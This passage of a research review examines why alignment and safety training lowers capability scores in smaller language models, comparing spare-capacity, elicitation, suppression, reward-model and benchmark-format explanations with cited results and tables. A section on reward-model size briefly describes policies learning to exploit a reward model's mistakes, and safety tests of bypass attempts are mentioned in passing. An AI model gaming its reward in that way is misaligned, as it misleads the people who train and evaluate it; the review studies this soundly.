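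Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, compared the directions of each safety update with those in which the original matrix already acts. On a measure where zero means perpendicular, the similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did, but changed the model's internal states on harmless inputs less. According to Young, the loss of capability stayed within about 1 percent.

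It is less clear that the perpendicular directions protected the old skills. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found less overlap when they used LoRA, but the difference was sometimes small. Removing more of the overlap from a finished update improved the results only modestly, and not on every test.

Low rank does not protect old skills by itself, either. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models of 7B and 8B parameters to refuse harmful requests, using LoRA as a comparison method. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the 7B model fell from 64.3 to 57.3 after full fine-tuning and to 51.4 with LoRA. After a second stage of training on preferences, it scored 51.9 with full fine-tuning and 29.4 with LoRA. They used a learning rate a hundred times higher for LoRA, so the adapters may have changed the model too much.

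### Keeping updates away from old skills

Other methods leave the rank alone and restrict the direction of the update. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this for reinforcement learning in four steps:

1. They run 1,000 texts on common sense, mathematics and code through the model and record the inputs that reach each weight matrix W. These inputs form the columns of a matrix K.
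2. They compute K × Kᵀ. Its eigenvectors are directions in the space of inputs, and its eigenvalues show how strongly the texts use each direction.
3. They keep only the directions with eigenvalues below 0.0005, which the texts hardly use.
4. During safety training, they project every update onto those directions.

An update Δ of this kind satisfies ΔK ≈ 0, so (W + Δ)K ≈ WK, and the matrix gives almost the same outputs as before on the general texts. For example, if a matrix has one output and weights (3, 1), and every general input is a multiple of (1, 1), an unrestricted safety update of (4, 2) would raise the output on (1, 1) from 4 to 10. Projection changes the update to (1, −1), and the new weights (4, 0) still give 4. On a harmful request with input (2, 1), the output changes from 7 to 8, so the model can still learn to treat that request differently.

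Projection and W-DOOR, an earlier safety-training method, made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct similarly safe, but only W-DOOR lowered its school mathematics score. Both reduced the share of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of dangerous requests, from 13.8 to 0.5 percent. Of the other six safety tests, projection did better on four and W-DOOR on two. The mathematics score fell from 81.7 to 57.9 percent with W-DOOR and was 82.0 percent with projection.

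Niu and colleagues also ran the same reinforcement learning with and without projection. This comparison isolates the effect of projection better than the one with W-DOOR, which differs from the projection method in other ways too. Without projection, the model became safe but lost a good deal of general capability. Adding a KL penalty protected the capabilities but made the model much less safe. Projection largely avoided both problems.

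The directions that general texts hardly use are close to what spare capacity would mean in a finished layer, so this study partly supports the hypothesis. It suggests that 7B and 8B models have spare room and that safety training fits into it. When the researchers raised the number of general texts from 500 to 2,000, the model kept its skills better but became less safe, which they attribute to a smaller set of free directions. This result is consistent with a shortage of room. However, K × Kᵀ is a sum over all the recorded inputs, so unless the researchers rescaled it, more text would push more directions over a fixed threshold even if the extra text used no new directions. They also tested no small models, where the room should run out if the hypothesis is right.

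### Two protected directions at three model sizes

Sun and colleagues protect far fewer directions. Their constraint applies to the old loss instead of the outputs of each layer. For a small change Δθ in the parameters,

change in old loss ≈ g · Δθ

where g is the gradient of the old loss. If Δθ is perpendicular to g, the old loss stays the same to first order, meaning that only effects of the curvature remain.

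They compute one such gradient from 200 examples of helpful answers and another from 200 examples of truthful ones. From these they form two perpendicular directions of length 1, u₁ and u₂, and subtract both components from every safety gradient:

new gradient = g_safe − (g_safe · u₁) u₁ − (g_safe · u₂) u₂

They recompute the two directions every few steps because the gradients change as the model does. When they computed the directions only once in a 7B model, IFEval ended at 58.0, hardly better than the 57.3 from ordinary fine-tuning. With regular updates, it ended at 63.0.

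This method removes even a component that would have helped the old skill, which the gradient surgery of Yu and colleagues would keep. It is meant to leave the old losses unchanged.

The researchers started with the instruct versions of three sizes of Qwen2.5. They trained these models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusals or direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The table gives the tax on IFEval and the gain on StrongReject, a test of resistance to attempts to bypass a model's safety training. Both are differences in points, calculated from the published scores.

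| Size and training | Tax, ordinary | Tax, projected | Safety gain, ordinary | Safety gain, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, SFT | 5.4 | −1.3 | 48.1 | 47.0 |
| 3B, SFT | 3.3 | 0.7 | 26.1 | 23.9 |
| 7B, SFT | 7.0 | 1.3 | 45.7 | 42.6 |
| 0.5B, DPO | 6.5 | 0.2 | 36.3 | 41.5 |
| 3B, DPO | 2.2 | 1.8 | 16.7 | 21.3 |
| 7B, DPO | 1.1 | 0.9 | 18.8 | 27.8 |

With ordinary DPO, the tax falls steadily as model size increases, as the hypothesis predicts. But the 0.5B model also gained about twice as much safety as the two larger models, so its tax may be higher simply because the training changed it more. With SFT, the 7B model has the highest tax.

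The 0.5B results are a serious problem for the hypothesis. If this model had lost its ability to follow instructions because it had no room for safety, removing two directions from the updates could not have helped, because the projection adds no parameters and, if anything, leaves slightly less room for the new objective. Yet the tax almost disappeared with DPO and became a small gain with SFT, while the model became about as safe as before or safer.

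This argument works only if the model learns the new objective equally well with and without projection. In the table, the safety gains at 0.5B are similar or larger with projection, so the condition holds there. It holds less well for the 7B model with SFT, which lost 3 points of safety on StrongReject and almost 7 on a set of toxic conversations.

The evidence has other limits. IFEval is only one test, and the results on MMLU are more mixed. With DPO, projection slightly lowered the MMLU score at all three sizes. The models had also already been through alignment training, so they may have needed only a small adjustment to refuse more requests. A model without that training might need a larger one. Sun and colleagues claim only that interference between gradients is one important cause of the tax.

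### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied a broader kind of alignment training. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations and then trained it on the helpfulness and harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues. In each round, they had the model generate several answers to each prompt, kept the one that a reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the model on the answers they kept. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation from French got steadily worse, while commonsense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

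They tried many remedies, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, and LoRA. All of them reduced the tax, but they also reduced the reward. The best compromise in nearly every comparison came from averaging each weight before and after RLHF:

averaged weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after

The averaged model has the same size as the other two. It recovers part of its old skill because it moves only part of the way from its starting point. This may be worthwhile because, under the approximation Watts and colleagues used for forgetting, damage grows with the square of the distance. Going half as far would then cause a quarter of the damage, while the reward may fall by half or less. This can't be the whole explanation, because stopping training early also shortens the distance but did less well.

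When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first third of the layers, the model improved at the old tasks and also earned a higher reward. This fits badly with the idea that alignment displaced the old skills, because restoring displaced skills in those layers should have made the model less aligned. It seems that RLHF had changed those layers in ways that helped neither the old tasks nor alignment. Lin and colleagues instead think that both objectives use similar low-level features, and that an average of two models has a more varied set of them.

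They then chose a separate α for each third of the network. On Zephyr-7B-β, a model already trained on preferences, this raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. GPT-4 preferred 9.3 percent of its answers to a reference model's, up from 8.1 percent. These gains are small, and the researchers state that they have not fully eliminated the tax.

Averaging can also undo much of the alignment. When Sun and colleagues averaged the weights of their 7B model after SFT, its IFEval score recovered from 57.3 to 61.7, but its StrongReject score fell from 90.5 to 66.7. Projection recovered more of the skill and reduced safety by only about 3 points. A recovery through averaging is therefore weaker evidence about capacity, unless the averaged model is as well aligned as the model before averaging.

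Replay worked less well here than in OpenAI's experiments. Lin and colleagues mixed in up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, but averaging still did better on two of three benchmarks. They suggest the replayed text was too small a sample, since it covered only about 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

### Small updates in a crowded network

These experiments count against the idea that alignment needs much storage, but a defender of the hypothesis could still argue that crowding among features causes the tax. A rank-1 correction responds to every input that points partly in its chosen direction, including inputs unrelated to safety. Because feature directions overlap more in narrower networks, the same correction would disturb an unrelated feature about four times as much at a width of 256 as at 4,096.

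This is a reasonable defense, but none of these studies tested rank-1 safety updates across a wide range of model sizes, and the failure at 1.5B has more than one explanation. The 0.5B result suggests that even a small network has directions in which it can learn to refuse without getting worse at following instructions. Crowding may make those directions harder for ordinary training to find.

The defender could also say that A depends on the training method. Full fine-tuning spreads a simple objective over dozens of directions in each layer, so it may use much more of the network than the objective requires. A small network might then run out of spare capacity under full fine-tuning but not under a method that uses less of the network. The defender would keep the inequality A ≤ C − U but attribute the tax as much to inefficient training as to small size.

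The published scores give little support to Young's suggestion that the mathematics and coding losses left after null-space training may reflect a real conflict between safety and those skills. In the 8B Llama model of Niu and colleagues, school mathematics rose by 1 point, a harder mathematics test fell by 0.5, and programming barely changed. The largest loss was 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following. In the Qwen model, scores rose slightly on all three mathematics tests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found a small remaining loss in mathematics and programming at 14B, but their 7B model improved on both.

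A conflict between safety training and instruction following would be easier to understand, because safety training teaches a model to refuse some instructions it would otherwise carry out. But the Qwen model's score on the same AlpacaEval test fell by almost nothing, so making a model safe does not always produce even this conflict.

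## Latent skills brought out by alignment training

Safety training needs only small updates, which suggests that much of the tax is avoidable, but this doesn't explain why the largest models of Bai and colleagues scored higher after RLHF than before it. The main rival to the spare-capacity hypothesis is that these gains come from elicitation. A pretrained model often has skills that a plain prompt fails to bring out, and alignment training can make the model use them. If large models have more of these latent skills, the same training will raise their scores more, and the gain may hide a loss as large as the one in small models.

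### A loss and a gain in one score

A benchmark score records only the combined effect:

measured tax = skill lost − skill elicited

Suppose that alignment training lowers the scores of a small model and a large model by 4 points each, while elicitation adds 1 point to the small model's score and 6 points to the large one's. The small model then has a tax of 4 − 1 = 3 points, and the large model has a tax of 4 − 6 = −2 points, which is a bonus of 2 points. Capacity does not explain this difference, because both models lost the same 4 points.

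Losses of 4 and 1 with gains of 1 and 3 would give the same two results, and in that case larger models would lose less. We can't distinguish these cases from scores taken before and after training, so a tax that falls with size is not by itself evidence that the loss falls with size.

Elicitation can produce the pattern only if large models have more skills than small ones and plain prompts fail to bring out many of those skills. Huang and colleagues found in their pretraining experiments that larger models learn rarer tasks. Wei and colleagues point out that GPT-3 did much worse zero-shot than few-shot on reading comprehension and question answering. They suggest that a bare question looks too little like pretraining text. A base model may respond to a question by writing more questions, even if it has learned the answer.

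### Gains that disappear when the prompt contains examples

Examples in a prompt bring out some of the same skills as alignment training. If the examples already bring out a skill, alignment training should add little. This happened in the 13B and 52B models, whose zero-shot performance improved after alignment training while their few-shot performance stayed level.

A pure capacity account predicts about the same tax with and without examples in the prompt, because examples can't bring back a displaced skill. Capacity alone therefore doesn't explain why the result depends on the prompt.

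Elicitation explains both results without relying on a coincidence, but other explanations are possible. Few-shot scores are usually higher to begin with, which leaves less room for improvement. RLHF might also have taught the models something and, coincidentally, made them worse at using examples.

If examples in the prompt bring out everything a model can do, the few-shot tax is an estimate of only the ability lost in alignment training. This estimate is close to zero for Bai and colleagues' large models, but not for OpenAI's 175B model trained without the pretraining mix. Elicitation therefore can't explain why the two studies found different losses in very large models.

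The large code models provide stronger evidence of elicitation. They improved at Python after RLHF, although they could have learned little programming from its conversational training. Bai and colleagues presume that the models became better at following instructions in general. They also tried replacing RLHF with a prompt that described a helpful assistant and included a few sample conversations, a couple of them about code. The prompt raised the code model's score on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, slightly more than RLHF did. A prompt changes no parameters, so the base model must already have had the skill.

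Before RLHF, the researchers used context distillation, which trained each model to predict without a prompt what a 52B model predicted with one. The 52B model was therefore learning to imitate its own prompted behavior, which is elicitation almost by definition. Because the benchmarks compare the RLHF models with plain pretrained models, some of the zero-shot bonus may come from context distillation rather than from training on human preferences.

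Wei and colleagues' results with their 137B model also fit this explanation. On seven tests of commonsense and of working out what a pronoun refers to, the model only had to complete a sentence or paragraph, much as in pretraining. Instruction tuning helped on just three of them, which makes sense if plain prompts already brought out those skills. The researchers also tuned the model on the same datasets but left out the instructions or replaced them with the dataset's name. This version did much worse on new tasks than the instruction-tuned one, although it had essentially the same answers to learn, so the benefit evidently came from learning to respond to instructions.

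One of their results fits less well with the idea that instruction tuning only makes existing skills easier to reach. They froze the tuned and untuned models and, for each of several tasks, used gradient descent to train ten vectors that were put in front of the input as a prompt. If the idea were right, these trained prompts should have brought out the same skills in the untuned model. But the tuned model still performed better, even when the prompts were trained on a full training set. Either ten vectors are too few to bring out every skill, or instruction tuning also taught the model something new.

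### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (2023) presents the strongest version of the elicitation view. Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which format to use with users. The paper infers that a small set of examples should be enough. Fine-tuning a 65B model on 1,000 prompts, with answers in the style of a helpful assistant, produced a strong assistant. If the hypothesis is right, alignment training has very little to store, which would undermine premise 2.

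In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence by having Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 requests and checking, at each token, what the untuned model would have written next. (This is a different group from the one that averaged weights before and after RLHF.) The chat model's token was the untuned model's first choice in 77.7 percent of cases and among its top three in 92.2 percent. The tokens that differed most mainly concerned style and safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

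These percentages overstate how similar the two models are. At every position, the untuned model was continuing text that the chat model had written, so that text had already set the opening and direction of the answer. The models differed most near the start, where a few different words can lead to a completely different answer.

Lin and colleagues also tried to replace alignment training with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, containing general instructions and three sample answers. OpenAI's models rated the resulting answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. The table gives the average ratings.

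| Model | Untuned, plain prompt | Untuned, three examples | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the prompt, the untuned 70B Llama did better than its aligned version, while the untuned 7B Llama did worse than its own. The Llama results seem to support the idea that large models have more latent skills to bring out. But untuned Mistral-7B, which is no larger than the small Llama, also beat its aligned version, so the quality of pretraining seems to matter as well as size.

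Elicitation can explain an alignment tax that falls with size only if the gain is larger in large models. In this study, the gains didn't grow with size. The examples added 1.43 points at 7B and 1.41 at 70B, and alignment training added 1.57 and 1.34. The 70B model was closer to the top of the scale, which may have limited its gain, and much of the improvement at both sizes was in safety.

### Tests of skill instead of style

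Ratings of chat answers may be the wrong way to test the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on either the 1,000 LIMA examples or 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7 percent of new mathematics problems, and the mathematics version solved 46.5 percent. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4 percent of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24 percent of the time. A model can therefore look well aligned in such comparisons while getting most of the mathematics wrong.

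Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the model's mistakes by type. After 100 examples the model had largely learned the required format, but its reasoning errors kept decreasing up to the full 7,500. Accuracy followed a power law in the number of examples. They conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

Their experiments also provide the clearest sign that the gain grows with model size. Llama models of about 70B parameters scored higher than those of about 7B trained on the same data, and in some cases the gap widened as the data increased. But the models were trained on the same kind of task they were tested on, so the training could have taught a skill as well as elicited one. The researchers leave open whether the models reasoned better or learned to apply the reasoning they already had.

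One of their side results looks like elicitation. They asked Llama-3-8B about 100 news events from after its knowledge cutoff. It got 8 percent right before they trained it on multistep questions that contained no newer facts, and 32 percent right afterward. The training could not have supplied the answers, so the model must have made better use of what it knew or become better at guessing.

Other critics also separate style from reasoning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from changes to its output layer alone. These changes were enough to make models safe and less toxic, but they left a gap on mathematics and truthfulness. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise suggests that reasoning is less superficial than earlier work implied.

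Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition that makes it a matter of degree:

complexity of a task, given a model = length of the shortest program that reaches a target score by using that model

The program can contain a prompt, fine-tuning examples or adapter weights. If a few hundred bytes are enough to reach a high score, the model already had nearly everything it needed. For example, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2 percent on school mathematics, while the untuned models in the study scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent.

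This definition weakens the earlier criticisms. Accuracy can keep rising with more examples because the last few points require more information than the first. The output layer is also a poor place to look for short programs, since changing it alone took more bits than other methods and gave lower scores.

The definition also shows how elicitation could depend on model size even when a small model has enough capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, the 4,358 bits would take up less than 0.02 percent of even a 13M model's storage. But a small model lacks the mathematical skills that such a short program would bring out.

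But not everything that post-training adds takes so few bits. The untuned SmolLM3, a 3B model, needed a program of about 50 billion bits to reach its best mathematics score, 58.4 percent. That is roughly the size of the whole model at 16 bits per parameter. After the developers' post-training, the best score was 82.8 percent, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly raised it. The higher maximum suggests that post-training taught the model some mathematics, particularly since the post-training data included training problems from the same benchmark. The untuned model might also have done better with a program the researchers did not find. They stress that their program lengths are only upper bounds.

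### Does reinforcement learning add skills?

A similar dispute concerns reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after this training by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

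pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The trained models did better than the base models when k was small and worse when k was large. The paper concludes that the training made models more likely to find solutions they could already reach, without enabling them to solve new problems.

For example, suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves problem A in 30 percent of its attempts and problem B in 2 percent, so its average chance of solving a problem is 16 percent with one attempt and 93 percent with 100. If training raises A to 90 percent and lowers B to zero, the average becomes 45 percent with one attempt and 50 percent with 100. Training has then produced a bonus of 29 points with one attempt and a tax of 43 points with 100. Most benchmarks allow one attempt, so they would record only the bonus.

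In Bai and colleagues' 52B code model, by contrast, RLHF raised the HumanEval score for every k from 1 to 100, using the best sampling settings for each model. The prompted base model did better still for many values of k, so the gain need not reflect a new skill. A base model's score with a plain prompt can therefore underestimate its ability, even with a hundred attempts.

The conclusion that reinforcement learning adds nothing new is also too broad. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that it can take a model beyond its base version if the training follows a curriculum, usually from easier problems to harder ones. This is plausible because when a model never solves a problem, all its attempts get the same score and the policy gradient provides no learning signal. Practice on easier problems might make an occasional success possible.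 The 2025 paper itself found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, can add new ways of reasoning.

RLHF rewards answers that people prefer, so it offers even less opportunity to teach a model mathematics or programming than training that rewards correct solutions. Its gains on mathematics and programming tests are therefore more likely to come from drawing out skills the model already had.

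### Skills that are lost and skills that are unused

Alignment training can also suppress a skill, the reverse of eliciting it, so that the skill stays in the weights but goes unused. A loss of this kind doesn't support premise 3, which requires the skill to be displaced.

Some skills that seem lost after tuning may only be suppressed. Lin and colleagues mention that Llama-2-70B-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, which it could presumably still invent. They also cite a test in which instruction tuning on one dataset lowered a 13B Llama model's score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, from 36.9 to 2.8. Many of these tasks offer only a few options, so guessing alone should score well above 2.8. The tuned model had probably stopped answering in a form the test accepted.

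Other cases are ambiguous. Untuned Mistral-7B, given the three-example prompt, gave the correct answer that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, but the official tuned version's answer was that it hadn't. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign of forgetting, but one wrong answer can't show whether the fact was gone from the weights.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) argues that some apparent forgetting is a loss of "task alignment", meaning how a model applies its knowledge to a particular task, not how well it matches human preferences. Freezing the bottom layers during later training reduced the forgetting substantially, though replay worked much better. According to *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), which builds on this work, the model's internal representations remain intact,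 and fine-tuning only the output layers can restore performance.

If later training left the internal representations intact, it's unclear why freezing the layers that produce them should help so much. Some of the damage may be in layers before the output layers, and replay's advantage over freezing is also consistent with this.

Quick recovery is nevertheless good evidence against displacement. Suppose a model knows 10,000 unrelated facts, and new training lowers its recall from 95 to 20 percent. Researchers then fine-tune it on 100 of the facts, and its recall of the other 9,900 rises to 85 percent. The 100 examples contain no information about the others, so most of the facts must have stayed in the weights. Displacement could explain at most 10 points of the 75-point drop, because recall regained the other 65. The facts still missing might be displaced or suppressed.

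The argument is weaker for a skill that follows a rule, such as addition, because a capable model might relearn the rule from 100 examples. Alignment training may also damage a skill without erasing it, leaving an imprecise version in the weights that a little practice restores much faster than learning from scratch would. If the model loses its alignment as the old skill returns, the two may have been competing for the same parameters.

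### Capacity in the loss and elicitation in the gain

With suppression included, the measured tax has three parts:

measured tax = skill displaced + skill suppressed − skill elicited

Spare capacity and elicitation are compatible explanations, because spare capacity concerns the skills that alignment training displaces, while elicitation accounts for the gains that spare capacity can't explain. A small model might lose skills because it has no spare capacity, and have few latent skills to make up for the loss. A large model might lose few skills and have many latent ones that training can bring out.

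RLHF can make a model better in one respect and worse in another, even at 52B parameters. Bai and colleagues tested code models from 13M to 52B parameters on answers from a programming forum. After RLHF, the models were better at telling popular answers from unpopular ones but worse at predicting the text of either. The researchers think the predictions most likely got worse because the training objective changed, so the models may not have lost a skill.

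The same researchers also trained preference models, which score answers instead of writing them, on helpfulness and harmlessness together. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in the 13M model and by 1.5 percent in the 52B model. This suggests that interference shrinks with size. A prompt that failed to bring out a skill is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because a preference model only has to give a score. The small model may lack capacity, though small models may also be more sensitive to how researchers weight the losses.

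Capacity may also affect the gain indirectly. A small network learns fewer skills in pretraining, partly because it has less room for them, and alignment training can't elicit a skill that the network never learned. But this effect depends on total capacity, C, not spare capacity, C − U. A large model could have no spare capacity after pretraining and still have more latent skills than a small one.

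## Explanations that involve neither capacity nor latent skill

Adding a prompt, without further training, can lower test scores in small models and raise them in large ones. Askell and colleagues showed this in 2021 with a prompt of fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They placed it before Python problems from HumanEval and a similar test, QuixBugs, and gave these to models they had already fine-tuned on Python. On both tests, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, and the 13B and 52B models did noticeably better.

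The displacement account has the most trouble explaining why a prompt lowers small models' programming scores. A prompt changes no parameters, so the models can't have lost their programming skill, and removing the prompt would restore their old scores. Yet the pattern looks much like the one Bai and colleagues found on HumanEval after RLHF.

The two results may still have different causes. The prompted test also turned the problem into a request in a conversation, and the assistant's reply opened with a claim to have tested the function already. Some of the effect may come from this framing. Also, in the context distillation before RLHF, the small models imitated a prompted 52B model, so they may not have learned the confusion they show when prompted directly.

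On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, the same prompt and context distillation each slightly lowered accuracy. The prompt's effect did not depend significantly on model size, whereas we would expect small models to lose more than large ones if they were simply bad at handling a long prompt.

The difference may come from the code models' extra training on 100 billion tokens of Python after pretraining. The small code models may have lost some of their ability to follow a conversation during that stage. If so, the Python training displaced that ability, and the prompt only exposed the loss.

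### Capacity to read a prompt

A defender of the spare-capacity hypothesis could reply, plausibly, that reading a long prompt well also takes capacity. A small network may come out of pretraining poor at finding the relevant part of several thousand words. A narrow network can also carry less information about each input from layer to layer, so the conversations and the programming problem may interfere with each other.

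Another result from Askell and colleagues supports this. They gave the models the beginnings of toxic sentences, sampled 25 continuations of each and recorded the most toxic one. The prompt made this continuation less toxic in the larger models but more toxic in the smaller ones, so small models also got less of the intended benefit.

However, this claim differs from displacement because it concerns the network's total capacity, C, or the room it has while processing one input, whereas displacement depends on C − U. The remedies also differ. A shorter prompt might restore the score at once, but replay wouldn't help when only the prompt changes, because it protects skills that later training would overwrite.

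### The size of the reward model

In RLHF, the reward model only estimates what people prefer, and a model trained against it for long enough will learn to give answers that it scores too highly. Small reward models make more mistakes. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula for how often a reward model picks the more helpful of two answers. If the formula uses natural logarithms, it gives an accuracy of 65.7 percent for a 13M-parameter reward model trained on 80,000 comparisons, and 71.5 percent for a 52B model trained on the same number.

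To see when models begin to exploit these mistakes, the researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one for RLHF and the other only as a check. The two agreed at first, but later the one used in training gave higher scores. They ran this test at all seven model sizes, once with a 52B reward model throughout and once with a reward model the same size as the model being trained. They concluded that larger reward models are more robust. Models trained against the smaller ones eventually scored poorly on a 52B reward model.

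The models in the benchmark comparison came from separate runs, which could have followed either arrangement. If each had a reward model of its own size, the smallest models were also trained with the worst reward models, and that alone could make the tax fall with size. But this is a conjecture, because the robustness experiments measured reward, not benchmark accuracy.

A shared 52B reward model would not have made the comparison entirely fair either. Some of the small models were unstable even with a 52B reward model, probably because their answers differed from those in the feedback data.

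Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used a single 6B reward model for all three sizes of InstructGPT, so the 1.3B model did not have a worse reward model than the 175B model. But the 175B model was 29 times the size of its reward model, and a more capable model may be better at finding answers that a small reward model overrates. This could have contributed to its high tax when trained without the pretraining mix. However, in OpenAI's preliminary tests, 6B reward models led to models as strong as those trained with larger reward models. The choice of reward models may still be one reason why the two studies disagree about the effect of model size.

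To rule out this confound, a study must use the same reward model for policies of every size and train it on answers from all of them, so that it is about equally accurate for each. The study also needs people, or a second reward model, to check that the gains in reward are real.

### How far training moves each model

Models of different sizes may also end up at different distances from their starting points. That distance, measured by KL divergence, predicted forgetting in the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues. A small model may have to move further to learn the same behavior, because it is less likely to show that behavior at the start.

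Suppose that training raises the probability of a polite answer to 90 percent in two models. If the large model already gave such answers half the time, the divergence is at least

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

If the small model produced them only 5 percent of the time, the same calculation gives about 2.38, more than six times as much. The small model could then forget more even if the same amount of movement did equal damage to both models.

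Using the same KL penalty at every size does not guarantee equal movement. Bai and colleagues found that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. If the gain in reward is a√K, where K is the divergence and a is the slope, then the reward minus the penalty is a√K − λK. This is highest at

K = (a / 2λ)²

Doubling the slope quadruples the divergence. With λ at 0.02, for example, a slope of 0.1 gives a divergence of 6.25, and a slope of 0.2 gives 25.

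The slopes were roughly the same across model sizes when all the models trained with the same reward model, so equal penalties might lead to similar divergence. But Bai and colleagues used a penalty too weak to matter, so how far their models diverged must have depended mainly on the learning rate and the length of training.

Those two settings probably had opposite effects on how much the larger models changed relative to the smaller ones. The researchers set the learning rate at each size to a hundredth of the rate used in pretraining. Developers usually pretrain small models at higher rates, so the small models probably took larger steps. But the larger models trained for longer because their training was more stable. If the larger models changed more overall and still kept their skills, the advantage of size is greater than the benchmark scores indicate.

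Using the same learning rate for all model sizes can also put the large model at a disadvantage. Adam, the optimizer OpenAI used, changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step. A wider layer adds up more of these changes, so its output can shift further. For the 175B model, Ouyang and colleagues tried rates of 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.74 × 10⁻⁶, which are within the range they tried on the smaller models. This may have changed the 175B model more than the others and increased its tax. The researchers chose the final models by human ratings of the answers, which would not have revealed a loss in reading comprehension.

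The survey *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (Szep, Rueckert and colleagues, 2024) gives 5 to 50 millionths as the typical range of learning rates for supervised fine-tuning and describes 20 millionths as effective across popular models. However, using this value at every model size would not necessarily change each model by the same amount.

A study must therefore compare sizes at the same KL divergence, measured on the same prompts, and again at the same gain in reward. A higher tax in the small model at equal divergence would mean that each unit of divergence does more damage there. If the higher tax appeared only at equal reward, it would mean that the small model had to diverge further to achieve the same gain. Shenfeld and colleagues compared sizes in the second way, at equal accuracy on chemistry questions, and found no advantage for larger models.

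### Chance scores

The tests can hide a tax or create one. If a test has four options per question and a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, its expected score is

25 + 75 × share of answers it knows

Suppose a small model can answer 4 percent of the questions on a four-choice test without guessing, a large one can answer 60 percent, and alignment training halves both shares. If the models guess at random on the remaining questions, the small model's score falls from 28 to 26.5 percent and the large one's from 70 to 47.5 percent. Their taxes are 1.5 and 22.5 points, although both lost the same proportion of what they had learned.

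The small model's tax would also be hard to detect. With 1,000 questions, a score near 25 percent has a standard error of about 1.4 points from chance alone. If the guesses are independent, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points, which is larger than the tax.

OpenAI's results show to what extent low starting scores can explain why the tax was highest at 175B. The table gives zero-shot scores on two reading tests before alignment training and after RLHF without the pretraining mix. The last two columns are calculated.

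| Test and size | Before | After | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, 1.3B | 52.0 | 45.4 | 6.6 | 13% |
| SQuADv2, 6B | 58.7 | 47.4 | 11.2 | 19% |
| SQuADv2, 175B | 64.3 | 43.7 | 20.6 | 32% |
| DROP, 1.3B | 17.7 | 14.7 | 3.0 | 17% |
| DROP, 6B | 20.0 | 12.3 | 7.6 | 38% |
| DROP, 175B | 27.5 | 13.1 | 14.5 | 53% |

The largest model lost the most partly because it started highest, since all three sizes score about the same after RLHF. But a higher starting score does not fully explain the trend, because the share of its score that a model loses also rises with size, from 17 to 53 percent on DROP.

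### Answer formats

About half of the questions in SQuADv2 have no answer in the passage, and the instructions tell the model to reply "Not in background" to those. A model that gave this reply to every question would score about 50, more than any of the three models after RLHF. RLHF may have taught them to attempt an answer every time, or to decline in different wording, and either habit would lower the score even if reading comprehension were unchanged. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the few-shot prompts presumably showed the required reply, and the 175B model still lost 17.8 points with them.

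Bai and colleagues describe a similar difficulty. After RLHF, a model concentrates its probability on fewer answers, so it may hardly ever give any of the answers that a rigid test accepts. For example, when they tried to measure gender bias with sentences such as "The CEO was a", their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as plain models to continue with a gendered word. The comparison would have been mostly noise, so they rewrote the test.

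A mismatch between training and test formats probably lowers small models' scores more. Szep and colleagues cite evidence that models do worse when test prompts differ from those used in training, and that larger models cope better with unfamiliar formats. Alignment training adapts a model to conversation, while many benchmarks still use a plain-text format. A small model could then show a higher tax because it handles the old format less well, even if it has kept the skill.

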